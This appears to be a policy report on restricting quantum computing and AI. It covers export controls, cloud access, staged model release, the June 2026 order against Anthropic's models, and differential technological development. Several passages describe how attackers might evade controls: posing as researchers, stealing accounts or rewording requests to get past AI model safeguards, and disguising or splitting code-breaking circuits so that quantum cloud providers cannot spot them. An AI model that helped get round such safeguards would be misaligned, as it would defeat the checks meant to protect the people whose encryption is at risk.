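| Item | Machines that need it | Suppliers | Main weakness of controls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dilution refrigerators | Superconducting and some silicon machines | A handful, led by Bluefors and Oxford Instruments | Chinese factories now make their own |
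| Helium-3 | The same machines, for their refrigerators | Few, because it comes mainly from the decay of tritium | Older export rules cover it unevenly |
| Enriched silicon-28 | Silicon machines | A few plants | Some of the plants are in Russia and China |
| Control electronics | Nearly all | Few for the specialised cryogenic parts, many for the rest | Buyers can replace the common parts |
| Lasers and optical parts | Neutral-atom and trapped-ion machines | Many | Controls raise costs but seldom prevent a purchase |

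A country that cannot buy the refrigerators used to cool superconducting quantum computers could build machines from neutral atoms or trapped ions, which need lasers instead. These slow-clock machines could not be used to steal a Bitcoin payment in transit, but they could be used to decrypt recorded messages. Restricting refrigerator sales therefore does more to delay attacks that must finish within minutes than to protect recorded messages.

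AI chips are easier to control than quantum computing equipment. One company in Taiwan makes most of the advanced chips, and one in the Netherlands supplies nearly all the machines that print their finest patterns. The leading AI developers also need huge numbers of chips and replace them every few years, so a restriction can keep hindering them for as long as it lasts. A quantum laboratory needs only a few refrigerators and can use them for many years, so a gap of a few months in the rules may be enough to equip it. MERICS (2024), a German institute that studies China, says that controls on particular technologies are harder to design when nobody knows which kind of quantum computer will succeed. It also reports that the Chinese company Origin Quantum used German equipment to build its computer.

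Buyers can also get around chip controls by routing chips through other countries or renting them in a foreign data centre. A US rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 addresses both methods. It requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, with an exception for US-owned companies, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). It also restricts sales to overseas data centres that rent large amounts of computing power to Chinese companies.

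### Renting a quantum computer

Customers can run programs on a quantum computer over the internet without importing anything or having a refrigerator to cool the machine. US officials have generally not treated renting time on a computer as exporting it. *China's Quantum Ambition* reports that the House of Representatives voted 369 to 22 in January 2026 for the Remote Access Security Act, which would extend export controls to cloud access to quantum computers.

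The November rule on AI chips shows what such checks could look like. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) requires data centres to investigate their customers, including any direct or indirect ownership by people in China and other listed countries. But the rule doesn't cover quantum computers, and the companies that rent them out largely decide what checks to make, beyond ordinary duties such as refusing customers under US sanctions.

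Banks and cloud companies already check their customers, but people can evade these checks by using front companies or stolen accounts. A quantum computing provider might therefore also want to check what its customers run. It receives each program as a list of gates, and a circuit for Shor's algorithm is very large and has a recognisable structure. If the target is an RSA key, the circuit must also use the key's public modulus, N, which the provider could compare with published keys.

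Attacks on elliptic curves are easier to disguise. An attacker can add a random multiple of the fixed point G to the target's public key, as Bernstein does in his argument about elliptic curves, and correct the computer's answer afterwards. The provider might notice that somebody is attacking a key without learning whose it is. An attacker could also divide the work among several accounts, since Guang and colleagues have shown how to split one attack into 102 shorter runs. Researchers have also designed "blind" protocols that hide a program from the owner of the machine, but most need a quantum link between the customer and the computer, which a provider could decline to offer.

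Restricting access to quantum computers is not urgent in 2026, because no machine for rent can break a key that anyone relies on. Restrictions will probably be easiest to enforce when the first code-breaking machines appear, because there will be few of them and their owners will know they are valuable. Foreign providers are a harder problem, because a US law would not bind them. China Telecom's quantum cloud, Tianyan, has had more than 37 million visits from over 60 countries. Visits are a poor measure of serious use, but customers whom American companies turn away could go to a foreign provider instead.

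### Staged release of AI models

AI developers already restrict access by offering different versions of their models to different people. In June 2026, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 widely but limited access to the more capable Claude Mythos 5 because of fears about cyberattacks. Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, released in November, use the same underlying model. Fable has strong safeguards on cybersecurity and biology and is open to the public, while organisations that work in cybersecurity or biomedical research can apply for Mythos. This is meant to let defenders find and fix flaws before attackers have an equally capable tool.

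A company that restricts access to its AI model enforces the restriction itself, by vetting applicants and blocking dangerous requests. Attackers can pose as researchers, steal an approved user's account or look for wording that gets past the safeguards. They can also wait for a model that anyone can download to catch up, because the best of these are only some months behind the most capable models.

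Staged release probably works less well for cryptanalysis than for hacking. A request to break into a named company's server is easy to recognise as dangerous, but a question about symmetries of lattices looks like ordinary mathematics. A filter strict enough to have stopped the work on HAWK would also hinder mathematicians trying to make encryption safer.

### The June order against Fable and Mythos

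On 12 June 2026, three days after Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, the US government directed it to prevent foreign nationals from using them, and Anthropic took both models offline. *Anthropic says it has taken its latest AI models offline* (2026), an Associated Press report published by ABC News, describes the directive as the furthest Washington had yet gone in limiting who can use leading AI models.

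The order applied to foreign nationals, but the company disabled the models for everyone. A company can usually determine which country a customer is connecting from, but not the customer's citizenship. Unless it checks passports, it can be certain of obeying such an order only by shutting off access for all customers.

The government's reasons are disputed. *US blocks foreign access to Anthropic’s newest AI models over security risks* (Chow, 2026) reports that officials had found ways around the models' safeguards. Anthropic said the directive did not specify any national security concern, and called the episode a misunderstanding. It accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but under a law that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts". *US order to block foreign access to Anthropic’s top models* (Stanciuc, 2026) adds that Anthropic considered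 the order disproportionate.

The restrictions lasted 18 days. The Commerce Department lifted them on 30 June after a review of the security concerns, according to *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* (Miller, 2026). When Anthropic restored access, the government had still not told it the reason, according to *Anthropic Restores Claude Mythos and Fable Access* (Zafar, 2026).

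Ten days before the June directive, President Trump signed an executive order that set up a voluntary system for federal experts to examine the most advanced models for up to a month before release. Such a review would be a better way to find weak safeguards, because fixing them before release disrupts nobody's work. But developers can decline to take part, and a month may be too short to discover what a model can do in mathematics.

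### China's draft list

On 16 October 2026, China published a draft that would add 40 technologies to its list of banned and restricted exports. Of these, 23 concern AI, 12 solar power and five biomedicine. *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026), in the state-run newspaper Global Times, reports that the draft would ban exports of 14 and require a licence for the other 26. The bans would include the core technology of large AI models trained on sensitive national data, and AI agents that serve defence, core government work or key information infrastructure.

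China's draft covers deploying restricted models overseas but not using them through a programming interface, according to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026). It exempts technology that is already public through open-source releases or papers. The June order in the United States was nearly the opposite, since it targeted foreigners' use of models that stayed on the company's own computers. China's draft would keep the underlying technology at home but let foreigners continue using the service, so it would do little to stop a foreign attacker from using a Chinese model to look for weaknesses in encryption.

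China's commerce ministry calls the revision routine and not aimed at any country, according to Yicai Global's *China Proposes Export Controls on 40 AI, Biomedicine, and Solar Techs* (2026). The public could comment until 15 November. In the meantime, companies must register exports of the listed technologies, including those already under way, according to China Money Network's *China Proposes New Export Controls on AI Technology Amid US Trade Truce* (2026). Leonhard Xu, a consultant quoted there, says most controls are not bans.

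### What a delay is worth, and whether there has been one

The case for restriction is that it gives defenders time. In the earlier example, an organisation finishes its migration in 2035 and the old encryption fails in 2036. If export controls postponed the failure to 2038, payment card numbers would be exposed for one year instead of three, but medical records would still be exposed for 22 years, down from 24. A delay therefore helps most with secrets that expire soon, and it helps only if organisations keep replacing their encryption in the meantime.

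It also applies only to the countries under restriction and only to attacks that need a quantum computer. Exploiting the weaknesses that AI companies reported in December probably doesn't require one. Restricting AI models might delay the rediscovery of those weaknesses, but if Chinese models really are about 90 days behind, the head start is only a few months.

Nobody appears to have published a measured estimate of how much delay quantum export controls have caused. IISS researchers conclude, reasonably, that the controls probably slow access to some technologies and create friction for buyers of widely available parts. The best-documented case is that of dilution refrigerators, which Chinese organisations including QuantumCTek had begun producing in factories within two years of the first controls. If these match the imported ones, the controls delayed Chinese laboratories by perhaps two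 years at most, and probably less for those that had already stocked up or bought from Bluefors.

Controls may even have helped Chinese suppliers. *Export Controls Accelerate China's Quantum Supply Chain* (2025), a commentary from the British defence institute RUSI, argues that laboratories had little reason to work with domestic manufacturers until they lost access to foreign ones. But it also traces the foundations of China's supply chain to years of state support and to hints of US controls as early as 2018. China would probably have built its own refrigerators eventually, but the controls gave the manufacturers customers sooner.

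### The costs to science and alliances

Before the US rule, CNAS (2023), a security think tank in Washington, warned that early controls on quantum technology would probably do more harm than good by slowing innovation and handicapping American companies. The rule's exceptions for allies and foreign staff address part of that objection. *Quantum Technology and Export Controls*, in The Regulatory Review, reports that other scholars fear controls will fragment international research. The danger is real because the field's leading laboratories are spread around the world, although the evidence consists mostly of arguments rather than counts of lost projects or papers.

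Allies also have reasons to resent the restrictions. Bluefors and Oxford Instruments lose sales so that a policy led largely by Washington can work, and if they lose too many, the choke point disappears. RUSI expects Chinese suppliers to start exporting to Europe, where they could compete for the same customers. The June order on AI models treated citizens of allied countries the same as those of rivals. Some scholars already advise European governments to work with Japan and South Korea and depend less on US rules.

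Controls on quantum hardware still seem worth keeping where suppliers are few and allies apply the same rules, because the exceptions keep the harm to science fairly small. The case for controlling common lasers and electronics is weaker. Sudden orders based on nationality, like the one in June, are the hardest to justify because they cut off defenders along with attackers.

### Who would be able to break codes

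If controls on quantum computers succeed, the first code-breaking machines will belong to a few governments and companies, mostly in the United States and its allies, and perhaps in China. This would reduce the number of potential attackers, but each owner could read other people's recorded messages without competition and, if there were no international verification, without anyone knowing.

The US government would have several roles. It licenses exports, and in May 2026 it proposed to invest $2 billion in minority stakes in nine quantum companies. Its intelligence agencies would be among the first to want a code-breaking machine. The June order on quantum innovation requires intelligence and defence officials to study what larger commercial quantum computers mean for national security, with a first report due by June 2027 and annual reports after that. It does not specify who may use such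 a machine to break encryption, or who would have to approve that use. Companies that own the machines would face the same questions about their staff and customers.

A company with a capable unreleased AI model can search for weaknesses in encryption years before anyone has a large quantum computer, and staged release lets the company choose who else can search. A vetted bank in an allied country may get access while a university in a poorer country does not, even if both depend on the same encryption.

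Replacing vulnerable encryption reduces this concentration of power more reliably than any rule about access, because a quantum computer that can break only abandoned schemes is of little use for spying on new messages. Countries that are late to replace their encryption will stay exposed to whoever owns the first machines, and export controls do not protect them from the governments that impose those controls.

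## Deciding which technologies should come first

Export controls may delay a code-breaking quantum computer, and new encryption makes one less dangerous. A government that uses both is trying to have the protection in place before the machine arrives. The philosopher Nick Bostrom (2002) named this policy "differential technological development" in *Existential Risks*. It means slowing down dangerous technologies and speeding up beneficial ones, especially those that reduce the hazards of other technologies.

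### Changing the order instead of banning

Bostrom doubts that governments can stop a technology with large commercial value, because the world has many independent states and companies. Bans are hardest to enforce when the technology needs no rare materials or large factories. An imperfect ban on ozone-destroying chemicals still does some good, but a single breach of a ban on self-copying machines could be fatal. But governments have some influence over how fast each technology develops, and therefore over which comes first. For biotechnology, he wants them to promote vaccines, antiviral drugs, protective gear and sensors while delaying biological weapons for as long as possible.

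The history of bans mostly supports him. Sandberg recounts in *Differential Technology Development* how US export controls on encryption failed in the 1990s, largely because code is easy to copy. Controls on nuclear weapons have worked better because a bomb needs scarce materials and specialised plants. Bans on human cloning have held mainly because hardly anyone wants it. None of the bans he examined was completely effective.

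A technology is also more likely to be built when more developers decide independently whether to build it. Suppose 20 laboratories decide separately whether to build something harmful, and each has a 5% chance of wrongly judging it worthwhile. The chance that at least one goes ahead is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64%. Sandberg calls this the unilateralist's curse and points out that the same effect helps with protective technologies. If ten funders each have a 20% chance of backing a useful defence, the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.8¹⁰, or 89%.

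Sandbrink, Hobbs and colleagues (2022), in *Differential technology development*, turned Bostrom's idea into advice for research funders, regulators and companies. They distinguish technologies that increase a risk from those that reduce it, and they count three kinds as risk-reducing. Sandberg, one of the co-authors, explains the differences in his own chapter:

- A safety technology modifies the dangerous one. For example, electronic locks prevent unauthorised people from arming a nuclear weapon. A rented quantum computer that refused to run circuits for Shor's algorithm would be similar.
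- A defensive technology reduces the harm without changing the dangerous technology. Sandberg gives post-quantum encryption as a clear example.
- A substitute provides the same benefit with less risk, as solar power does when it replaces coal. If ordinary computers could predict chemistry accurately enough, they would be a substitute for some uses of quantum computers.

Solar power is the best evidence that people can deliberately speed up a technology's development. The price of solar panels has fallen by about 20% with each doubling of the total number shipped, so ten doublings cut it by almost 90%. But this took decades of investment, and faster efforts, such as the first atomic bomb and the moon landings, used a noticeable share of a superpower's budget.

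Sandbrink and colleagues have become more modest about the idea. In their 2022 working paper, they called it a principle of responsible innovation. In a 2023 revision, they described it as "one lens" that cannot replace broader governance. They dropped Bostrom's term from the journal version, *Risk-sensitive innovation* (2024), and concluded that people can sometimes foresee a technology's effects and sometimes change its timing, and that the approach requires both.

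### The vulnerable world hypothesis and defence-first acceleration

Bostrom later asked what would happen if a technology were so dangerous that civilisation's survival depended on which other technologies came first. In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), he compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most balls drawn so far have been white (beneficial) or grey (mixed). A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it.

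Bostrom imagines that anyone could set off a nuclear explosion by passing an electric current through metal between two sheets of glass. Physicists could not keep this secret for long, because others would rediscover it. A government could try to confiscate all glass and batteries, but some people would hide theirs, and a few would use them to destroy cities. Real nuclear weapons are hard to make, which he attributes to luck in how physics turned out.

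Bostrom hypothesises that continued technological development will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless the world leaves its "semi-anarchic default condition". In this condition, states cannot reliably stop individuals or small groups from breaking the law, and the world has no reliable way to solve global problems when vital security interests are at stake. People also have such varied motives that a few would destroy civilisation even at great cost to themselves. Bostrom defines devastation as anything at least as bad as the death of 15% of the world's population, or a fall of more than half in global output lasting over a decade. He leaves open whether the hypothesis is true, but thinks it would be unreasonable to be confident that it is false.

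A code-breaking quantum computer is a poor candidate for what Bostrom calls a "black ball", a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. Such a computer would be expensive, few people would own one, and a defence already exists. An engineered pathogen is a better candidate. Bostrom argues that a general ability to stop anyone from misusing such a technology would require real-time worldwide surveillance, which in some cases would have to be in place before the technology was invented. He also suggests narrower measures, such as having a few closely monitored companies make DNA to order instead of letting anyone buy a synthesis machine.

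A comment on the forum post *enlightenment values in a vulnerable world* quotes Bostrom as saying that the strength of the case for mass surveillance depends on how probable the vulnerable world hypothesis is. The comment is correcting a misreading by some readers, who take his argument as a call for mass surveillance now. Mass surveillance would still pose a serious problem, because a government able to stop every would-be mass murderer could also stop every dissident.

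In *d/acc*, Vitalik Buterin (2025), a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, wants defensive technologies to come first, without much central control. He calls his programme "decentralized and democratic, differential defensive acceleration". He would speed up technology in general, but favour tools that help people defend themselves over tools for doing harm. He also prefers technologies that spread power to those that let a small elite decide what is right for everyone. His examples of recent progress include open-source vaccines, growing interest in clean indoor air, and Community Notes, which lets users of the social network X add context to misleading posts.

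Bostrom and Buterin differ mainly over whether widely distributed defences would be enough. Buterin's programme would avoid the dangers of surveillance if vaccines and air filters could contain any pathogen, but it would fail if one attacker could kill millions before those defences took effect. Post-quantum cryptography suits his approach because people can install it without surveillance. But Bitcoin's difficulty in changing its signatures suggests that a network with no central authority may be slow to adopt even a defence that already exists.

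### A century of technology in a decade

All these plans assume that people have time to put the defence in place. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (MacAskill and Moorhouse, 2025) argues that AI could drive a century of technological progress in less than a decade, while institutions would still work at roughly their old speed.

MacAskill and Moorhouse begin their argument with an estimate that AI's total intellectual work is growing more than 500 times as fast as humanity's. Human research effort grows by less than 5% a year. AI's work grows much faster because each year developers use about 4.5 times as much computing power to train the largest models, better algorithms make that power about three times as effective, and improvements after the main training add roughly another factor of three.

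AI can do a small share of research for years and then suddenly do most of it. Suppose human researchers do 1,000 units of work a year and AI does one, but AI's output grows tenfold every year. After three years, AI does as much as all the humans. After four, it does ten times as much, and total research is 11 times what humans would do alone.

MacAskill and Moorhouse illustrate the consequences by imagining the events of 1925 to 2025 squeezed into ten years. The Manhattan Project would begin three months before the bombing of Hiroshima. In the Cuban missile crisis, President Kennedy would have 20 minutes to decide how to answer the Soviet ultimatum. People would still need as long as ever to think, negotiate and vote.

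Official procedures would also be slow. In 2020, the US drug regulator held a key meeting on the first COVID-19 vaccine almost a month after the trial results, partly because it must give at least 15 days' notice of such meetings. If technology moved ten times as fast, a one-month delay would put regulators as far behind as a ten-month delay does now, making the pacing problem far worse.

MacAskill and Moorhouse expect AI to speed up mathematics, computer science and computational biology the most, and to speed up fields that depend on slow or expensive experiments less. The evidence from 2026 fits this pattern. AI systems have found new attacks on encryption in days, but have done much less to speed up the building of quantum hardware. The doubling that METR estimated at Anthropic supports the argument that AI speeds up progress, but it is far from a tenfold acceleration of all technology.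 Governments could have trouble long before that point, because a modest acceleration in attacks is enough to disrupt a plan with little time to spare.

### What uneven acceleration does to a migration

Suppose a code-breaking machine is 10 years away and replacing the vulnerable encryption takes 8. The replacement finishes 2 years before the machine arrives, so no systems are exposed. If AI cuts the wait to 2 years but the replacement still takes 8, vulnerable systems are exposed for 6 years.

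If AI makes the attackers' work a times faster and the defenders' work d times faster, the exposure in years is

8/d − 10/a

or zero if the result is negative. In the example, a is 5 and d is 1. Defenders would need to become only four times faster to remove the exposure, because they started with a two-year lead.

AI can probably speed up some of the defenders' work. Programmers could use machine-checked proofs, like those Shirobokov's AI agents wrote for quantum programs in 2026, to show that new encryption software follows its standard for every possible input. This would replace some testing and catch bugs before release. However, a proof covers only the specified properties, so it could miss a vulnerability to timing attacks if the specification mentions only the program's output.

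Proofs also don't remove the need to replace smart cards and approve budgets. Suppose 5 of the migration's 8 years are spent on finding, writing and testing software, and the other 3 on purchasing, certification and replacing equipment. If AI makes the software work five times faster, the migration still takes 1 + 3 = 4 years.

| Case | Machine arrives after | Replacement takes | Exposure |
|---|---|---|---|
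| No acceleration | 10 years | 8 years | None |
| Only the attack speeds up fivefold | 2 years | 8 years | 6 years |
| Defenders' software work also speeds up fivefold | 2 years | 4 years | 2 years |
| Defenders' software work becomes instant | 2 years | 3 years | 1 year |
| All of the defenders' work speeds up fivefold | 2 years | 1.6 years | None |

The table covers only the years in which vulnerable systems are still running. Mosca's inequality implies that the longer data must stay secret, the sooner they are at risk.

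Cutting ten years to two is an extreme assumption for quantum hardware, but less extreme for a mathematical attack. In either case, starting the replacement a year earlier removes up to a year of exposure, whatever AI later does. Governments should use the time they have for the slow steps that AI cannot shorten, such as ordering new equipment and training staff.

### Five technologies compared

Encryption is an unusually easy case because people know both the danger and the defence. The table compares quantum computing with four other technologies, and its ratings are rough judgements. Synthetic biology designs new organisms or alters existing ones. Neurotechnology reads or changes brain activity. Molecular manufacturing would build objects with atomic precision by guiding individual molecules, but it does not yet exist in mature form.

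| Technology | Warning time | Ease of detection | Cost of entry | Defence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI | Often months | Large training centres are visible, copies of a finished model are not | Very high to build a leading model, low to use one | Partial: safeguards, monitoring, better software security |
| Quantum computing | Decades for encryption | Fair, but the last steps may be secret | Very high | Strong: post-quantum cryptography, but slow to install |
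| Synthetic biology | Varies, and can be very short | Poor, because dangerous and ordinary work look alike | Fairly low and falling | Partial: vaccines, clean air, DNA screening |
| Neurotechnology | Years for implants, less for headsets | Good for implants, poor for misuse of brain data | High for implants, low for headsets | Partial: consent rules, privacy law, secure devices |
| Molecular manufacturing | Probably long, unless AI shortens it | Poor once the technology is mature | Unknown, possibly low after the first success | None ready |

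Molecular manufacturing, if it ever works, would have the most worrying combination of traits. Bostrom thinks a destructive self-copying machine would be considerably easier to design than a worldwide defence against it, and that its makers would need no rare isotopes or conspicuous factories. But MacAskill and Moorhouse expect the technology to arrive only after AI has become much more capable. They see limited value in preparing now beyond having a few people develop expertise, which seems a reasonable use of scarce attention.

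Neurotechnology poses a different kind of risk. *The Ethical and Responsible Development and Application of Advanced Brain Machine Interfaces* treats risk as a threat to anything people value, including their identity, privacy and autonomy. An implant that leaks brain data harms its owner rather than endangering a whole population, as a virus might. Rules on consent and data therefore matter more than which device arrives first.

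A deliberate order is most needed in synthetic biology, where entry is relatively cheap and the defences are incomplete. MacAskill and Moorhouse recommend installing germ-killing ultraviolet light indoors, stockpiling advanced protective equipment and building systems to track new pathogens. Sandberg adds better screening of DNA orders. Current screening largely compares orders with lists of known dangerous organisms, so someone who designs something new might get past it. Ultraviolet light and masks work against many airborne pathogens, including those nobody has anticipated.

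### Mirror life

Biologists have already tried to stop dangerous mirror bacteria before anyone can create them. Many of the molecules in living things could exist in two mirror-image forms, like left and right gloves, but life uses only one form of each. Proteins consist of left-handed amino acids, for example, and DNA contains right-handed sugars. A mirror bacterium would consist entirely of the opposite forms, some of which chemists can make.

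Immune systems recognise and break down microbes with proteins whose shapes fit ordinary molecules. Most of these proteins would fit mirror molecules badly, so the body might hardly react to an infection with mirror bacteria. The viruses that normally kill bacteria could not reproduce in a mirror bacterium either. The bacterium would have trouble digesting much ordinary food, but it might live on simple nutrients that have no left- or right-handed form.

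In December 2024, 38 scientists, some of whom had worked towards creating mirror cells, warned in the journal *Science* that mirror bacteria could cause deadly infections in people, animals and plants. They asked researchers not to make mirror organisms, and funders not to fund such work, unless there was compelling evidence that it would be safe. They estimated that it would be at least a decade before anyone could make them. Their proposal would still allow research on individual mirror molecules, which cannot reproduce and could become medicines that the body breaks down slowly.

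As a precedent for this kind of restraint, Sandberg cites the 1995 protocol against blinding laser weapons, which states agreed to before anyone had used such weapons in battle. Mirror life meets some of his conditions for a successful ban, because few people want mirror bacteria and making the first ones would take a large, specialised effort. Researchers who depend on public funding and journals are also easier to influence than criminals.

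Restraint requires the least sacrifice at this stage, before companies or careers depend on the technology, but it may be hard to maintain. Some tools for making useful mirror molecules, such as a mirror version of the cell's protein-making machinery, would also bring scientists closer to creating a mirror bacterium. Scientists therefore have to agree on a stopping point well before the final step. If AI made the remaining research five times faster, the decade they expected to have would shrink to two years.

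Nobody could apply the same policy to quantum computers, because governments and companies want them for many purposes. A machine large enough to do valuable chemistry calculations could probably also break codes.

### Dual use and poor foresight

Many technologies are both dangerous and protective. Bostrom describes how Australian researchers trying to develop a contraceptive virus for pest mice accidentally made a mousepox virus that killed every unvaccinated mouse it infected and half of the vaccinated ones. They published the work openly. Gidney observed that better quantum circuits for useful applications also make code-breaking easier.

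Sandberg accepts that his approach works badly for general-purpose technologies, because their effects are varied and unpredictable. A plan to put "AI first" or "quantum computing last" is therefore too crude to be useful. Governments would do better to sequence particular steps, such as replacing the signatures on critical software before anyone rents out large quantum computers. Even then, developing a defence sometimes requires working with the threat first. Vaccine researchers may need to study a dangerous virus before they can protect people from it, although cryptographers could design post-quantum schemes without a quantum computer.

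Predictions about a technology's effects can also be badly wrong. Hiram Maxim, who invented an early machine gun, said it would make war impossible. In the 1960s, Soviet censors let the physicist Pyotr Ufimtsev publish his work on how surfaces reflect radar because they saw no military value in it. American engineers later used it to develop a stealth bomber.

Dangers are easier to foresee when they follow directly from what defines the technology. Physicists could tell that a nuclear bomb would be far more destructive than a chemical one before anyone built it, and Shor's algorithm showed just as clearly which encryption was at risk. *Social Control of Technological Risks* recommends assessing separately what people know about a risk and how well they can control it. The risk to encryption is well understood but hard to control. The article predicts the greatest difficulty with broad, poorly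 defined capabilities, a description that fits AI.

When dangers are hard to predict, defences against a whole class of them are a better investment than a defence against one predicted danger. Crypto-agility helps against attacks nobody has thought of yet, just as clean indoor air helps against unknown viruses.

### Competition between states

A country that slows down a dangerous technology may fall behind a rival that does not. *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* (2022) concedes that countries may struggle to coordinate well enough to delay risky technologies. Sandberg expects the approach to fail when states see their competition as zero-sum, where one side's gain is the other's loss.

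The difficulty of coordinating with rivals is a much stronger objection to slowing dangerous technologies than to speeding up defences. A country that replaces its encryption protects its secrets whether or not its rivals do the same. Most vaccines and air filters are also worth having without an international agreement.

Bostrom would go further and accept the use of force against a state that insisted on developing a dangerous technology, though only in extreme cases, where persuasion had failed and the technology was about to let almost anyone destroy the world. But a government would have to start a war based on a technological forecast, and such forecasts are often wrong.

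MacAskill and Moorhouse see a chance for agreement while nobody knows who will win the race to superintelligence (AI far more capable than people). The United States and China could each promise to share the benefits and respect the other's sovereignty. MacAskill and Moorhouse argue that a guaranteed 20% of the world's power is worth more to a country than a 20% chance of all of it. Once one side has won, it has little reason to make such a promise. An earlier promise would be hard to enforce, however, because the winner might be able to break it.

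### Whether good AI would make the other plans unnecessary

Some people who expect superintelligence think governments should concentrate on making it safe, because an uncontrolled AI would decide what happens, while a safe one could solve the remaining problems. Bostrom made part of this case in 2002, when he argued that superintelligence should arrive early because it could advise on policy and help people develop defences against dangerous nanotechnology sooner.

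*How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* argues that delaying advanced AI is probably worthwhile as long as each extra year of safety research lowers the risk from AI by more than other technologies add. For example, if a year's delay cut the risk from AI by 0.5 percentage points while other technologies added 0.2, waiting would reduce the total risk, but it would increase it once further research cut the risk from AI by only 0.1 points a year. These figures are invented, and nobody has reliable ones, so the argument can't be used to determine how long to wait.

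MacAskill and Moorhouse accept that people should leave some problems to later AI. There is little point in a long manual search for new drugs if AI will soon do it much better. But they argue against waiting when a danger may arrive before AI can deal with it, when an opportunity will close, or when the solution takes years to put into practice. Sandberg adds that superintelligence may create dangers that even it cannot handle.

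Encryption meets all three of MacAskill and Moorhouse's conditions for acting early. Later AI cannot make a message secret again once an attacker has read it, and even a perfect new algorithm is useless until people install it. When AI systems found weaknesses in current encryption in 2026, organisations could start moving to replacements immediately because NIST had published its first post-quantum standards in 2024.

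## Coordinating national rules across several technologies

The encryption weaknesses that AI models found in 2026 affected the work of several US agencies. NIST was responsible for civilian encryption standards, and the NSA could use the weaknesses for spying. The White House budget office and the National Cyber Director were already leading the switch to post-quantum cryptography, while other officials handled AI policy. Most governments likewise have separate laws, agencies and budgets for each field.

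| Field in the United States | Main legal basis | Bodies that do most of the work |
|---|---|---|
| AI | Executive orders and a voluntary accord with companies | SI Force, a White House task force |
| Quantum technology | National Quantum Initiative Act of 2018, two orders of June 2026 | White House science adviser, Energy Department, NIST |
| Biotechnology | Food, pesticide and plant-health laws | Food and Drug Administration, Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), Agriculture Department |
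| Cybersecurity | Information-security laws, a 2021 defence act | National Cyber Director, budget office, CISA, NSA |

Specialists can manage their own field well, but they may miss a danger that starts in another. The White House fact sheet *President Donald J. Trump Secures the Nation Against Advanced Cryptographic Attacks* lists an order on AI and cybersecurity and a memorandum on national security systems, both from June 2026. President Trump signed the two quantum orders the same month, and neither mentions AI, although AI agents have already made code-breaking circuits much shorter.

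### Four designs

If ten agencies each have to keep in touch with all the others, they have 10 × 9 / 2 = 45 relationships to maintain. A central body reduces that to ten. Proposals for such a body differ mainly in how much power it would have.

In *Coordinating Technology Governance*, Gary Marchant and the ethicist Wendell Wallach (2015) proposed a separate committee for each new technology. The committee would collect the laws, standards and voluntary codes that apply to the technology and look for gaps and overlaps. It would then bring regulators, companies and critics together to agree on who should fill each gap, and later check whether they had done so. It could not issue rules, so its influence would depend on its reputation for fairness. Because each committee would cover only one technology, a danger involving both AI and biotechnology could still fall outside both committees' responsibilities.

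A foresight office studies technologies before lawmakers have to decide about them. The US Congress created one, the Office of Technology Assessment, in 1972. Six senators and six representatives, split equally between the parties, chose its topics. Its staff described policy options and their likely effects but did not recommend one. Its 1987 report *Defending Secrets, Sharing Data* examined the NSA's growing influence over civilian encryption while Congress was deciding who should set the government's ordinary computer-security standards. Congress gave that job to the agency that became NIST.

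The office cost around $22 million a year and produced about 750 studies before a new Republican majority stopped its funding in 1995. Critics called it slow and said it duplicated other agencies' work, and some Republicans resented its sceptical reports on missile defence. Congress never repealed the law that created it, so lawmakers could reopen it by funding it again. GAO, the congressional audit office, has taken on some of the work and enlarged its technology team in 2019.

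Britain's Regulatory Horizons Council was a smaller body of independent experts who advised ministers. In 2021 it recommended that ordinary safety and environmental regulators oversee fusion power plants, which might otherwise have fallen under the licensing system for nuclear reactors. Parliament put this into law in 2023. The council's 2024 report on quantum technology favoured starting with standards and guidance, then adding binding rules for particular uses as they mature. The Regulatory Innovation Office has since taken over the council's work. The council had an easier task than the American office because the ministers it advised could act on its reports, and because the question of how to regulate one kind of power plant has a definite answer.

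The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy democracies, proposes a method rather than an institution. Its *Framework for Anticipatory Governance of Emerging Technologies* (2024) has five parts: guiding values, strategic intelligence (such as forecasting), public and industry involvement, agile regulation and international cooperation. Agile regulation means that officials test rules on a small scale and revise them as they learn.

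A government could apply this to encryption by agreeing in advance when to change a deadline. For example, it could bring a 2035 deadline forward by one year each time the best published estimate of the physical qubits needed to break RSA-2048 halved. The fall from 20 million to under a million between 2019 and 2025 would have brought the deadline forward four times, to 2031. That rule would be too crude to use alone, because some of the lowest estimates assume hardware that nobody has built, but officials would at least have to explain why they were ignoring it. The OECD's framework leaves such commitments to each government, and a government could follow all five parts without restricting anything.

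The most powerful design is a single technology regulator that could license AI models, quantum computers and biological work. It alone would be responsible for any gap in the rules. But it would need expertise in very different subjects, and a mistake in its general approach would affect all of them.

Two US reorganisations give reasons for caution about creating a single regulator. The Atomic Energy Commission both promoted nuclear power and regulated its safety, until Congress split it up in 1974 because the two jobs conflicted. A single technology regulator would face a similar conflict if ministers also told it to help their country win a technological race. In 2002 Congress combined 22 agencies into the Department of Homeland Security, and GAO put the merger on its list of high-risk programmes the following year. A merger can take years to work properly, and AI would keep advancing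 in the meantime.

### Nanotechnology and recombinant DNA

The US National Nanotechnology Initiative is the best test of what a committee can do without regulatory power. Since 2000, it has coordinated more than $40 billion of research on materials and devices measured in billionths of a metre. Each agency keeps its own budget, while a small central office publishes joint plans and helps agencies share laboratories. Scientists gained access to equipment that a single agency might not have bought.

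The initiative did less well on safety. In 2008 a National Research Council panel found that the initiative's plan for studying health and environmental risks lacked essential parts of a research strategy. The central office could not order an agency to pay for a missing study. The EPA invited companies to report voluntarily on the nanomaterials they made. It estimated in 2009 that companies had not reported about 90% of the different materials likely to be on the market. The agency made some reporting compulsory only in 2017.

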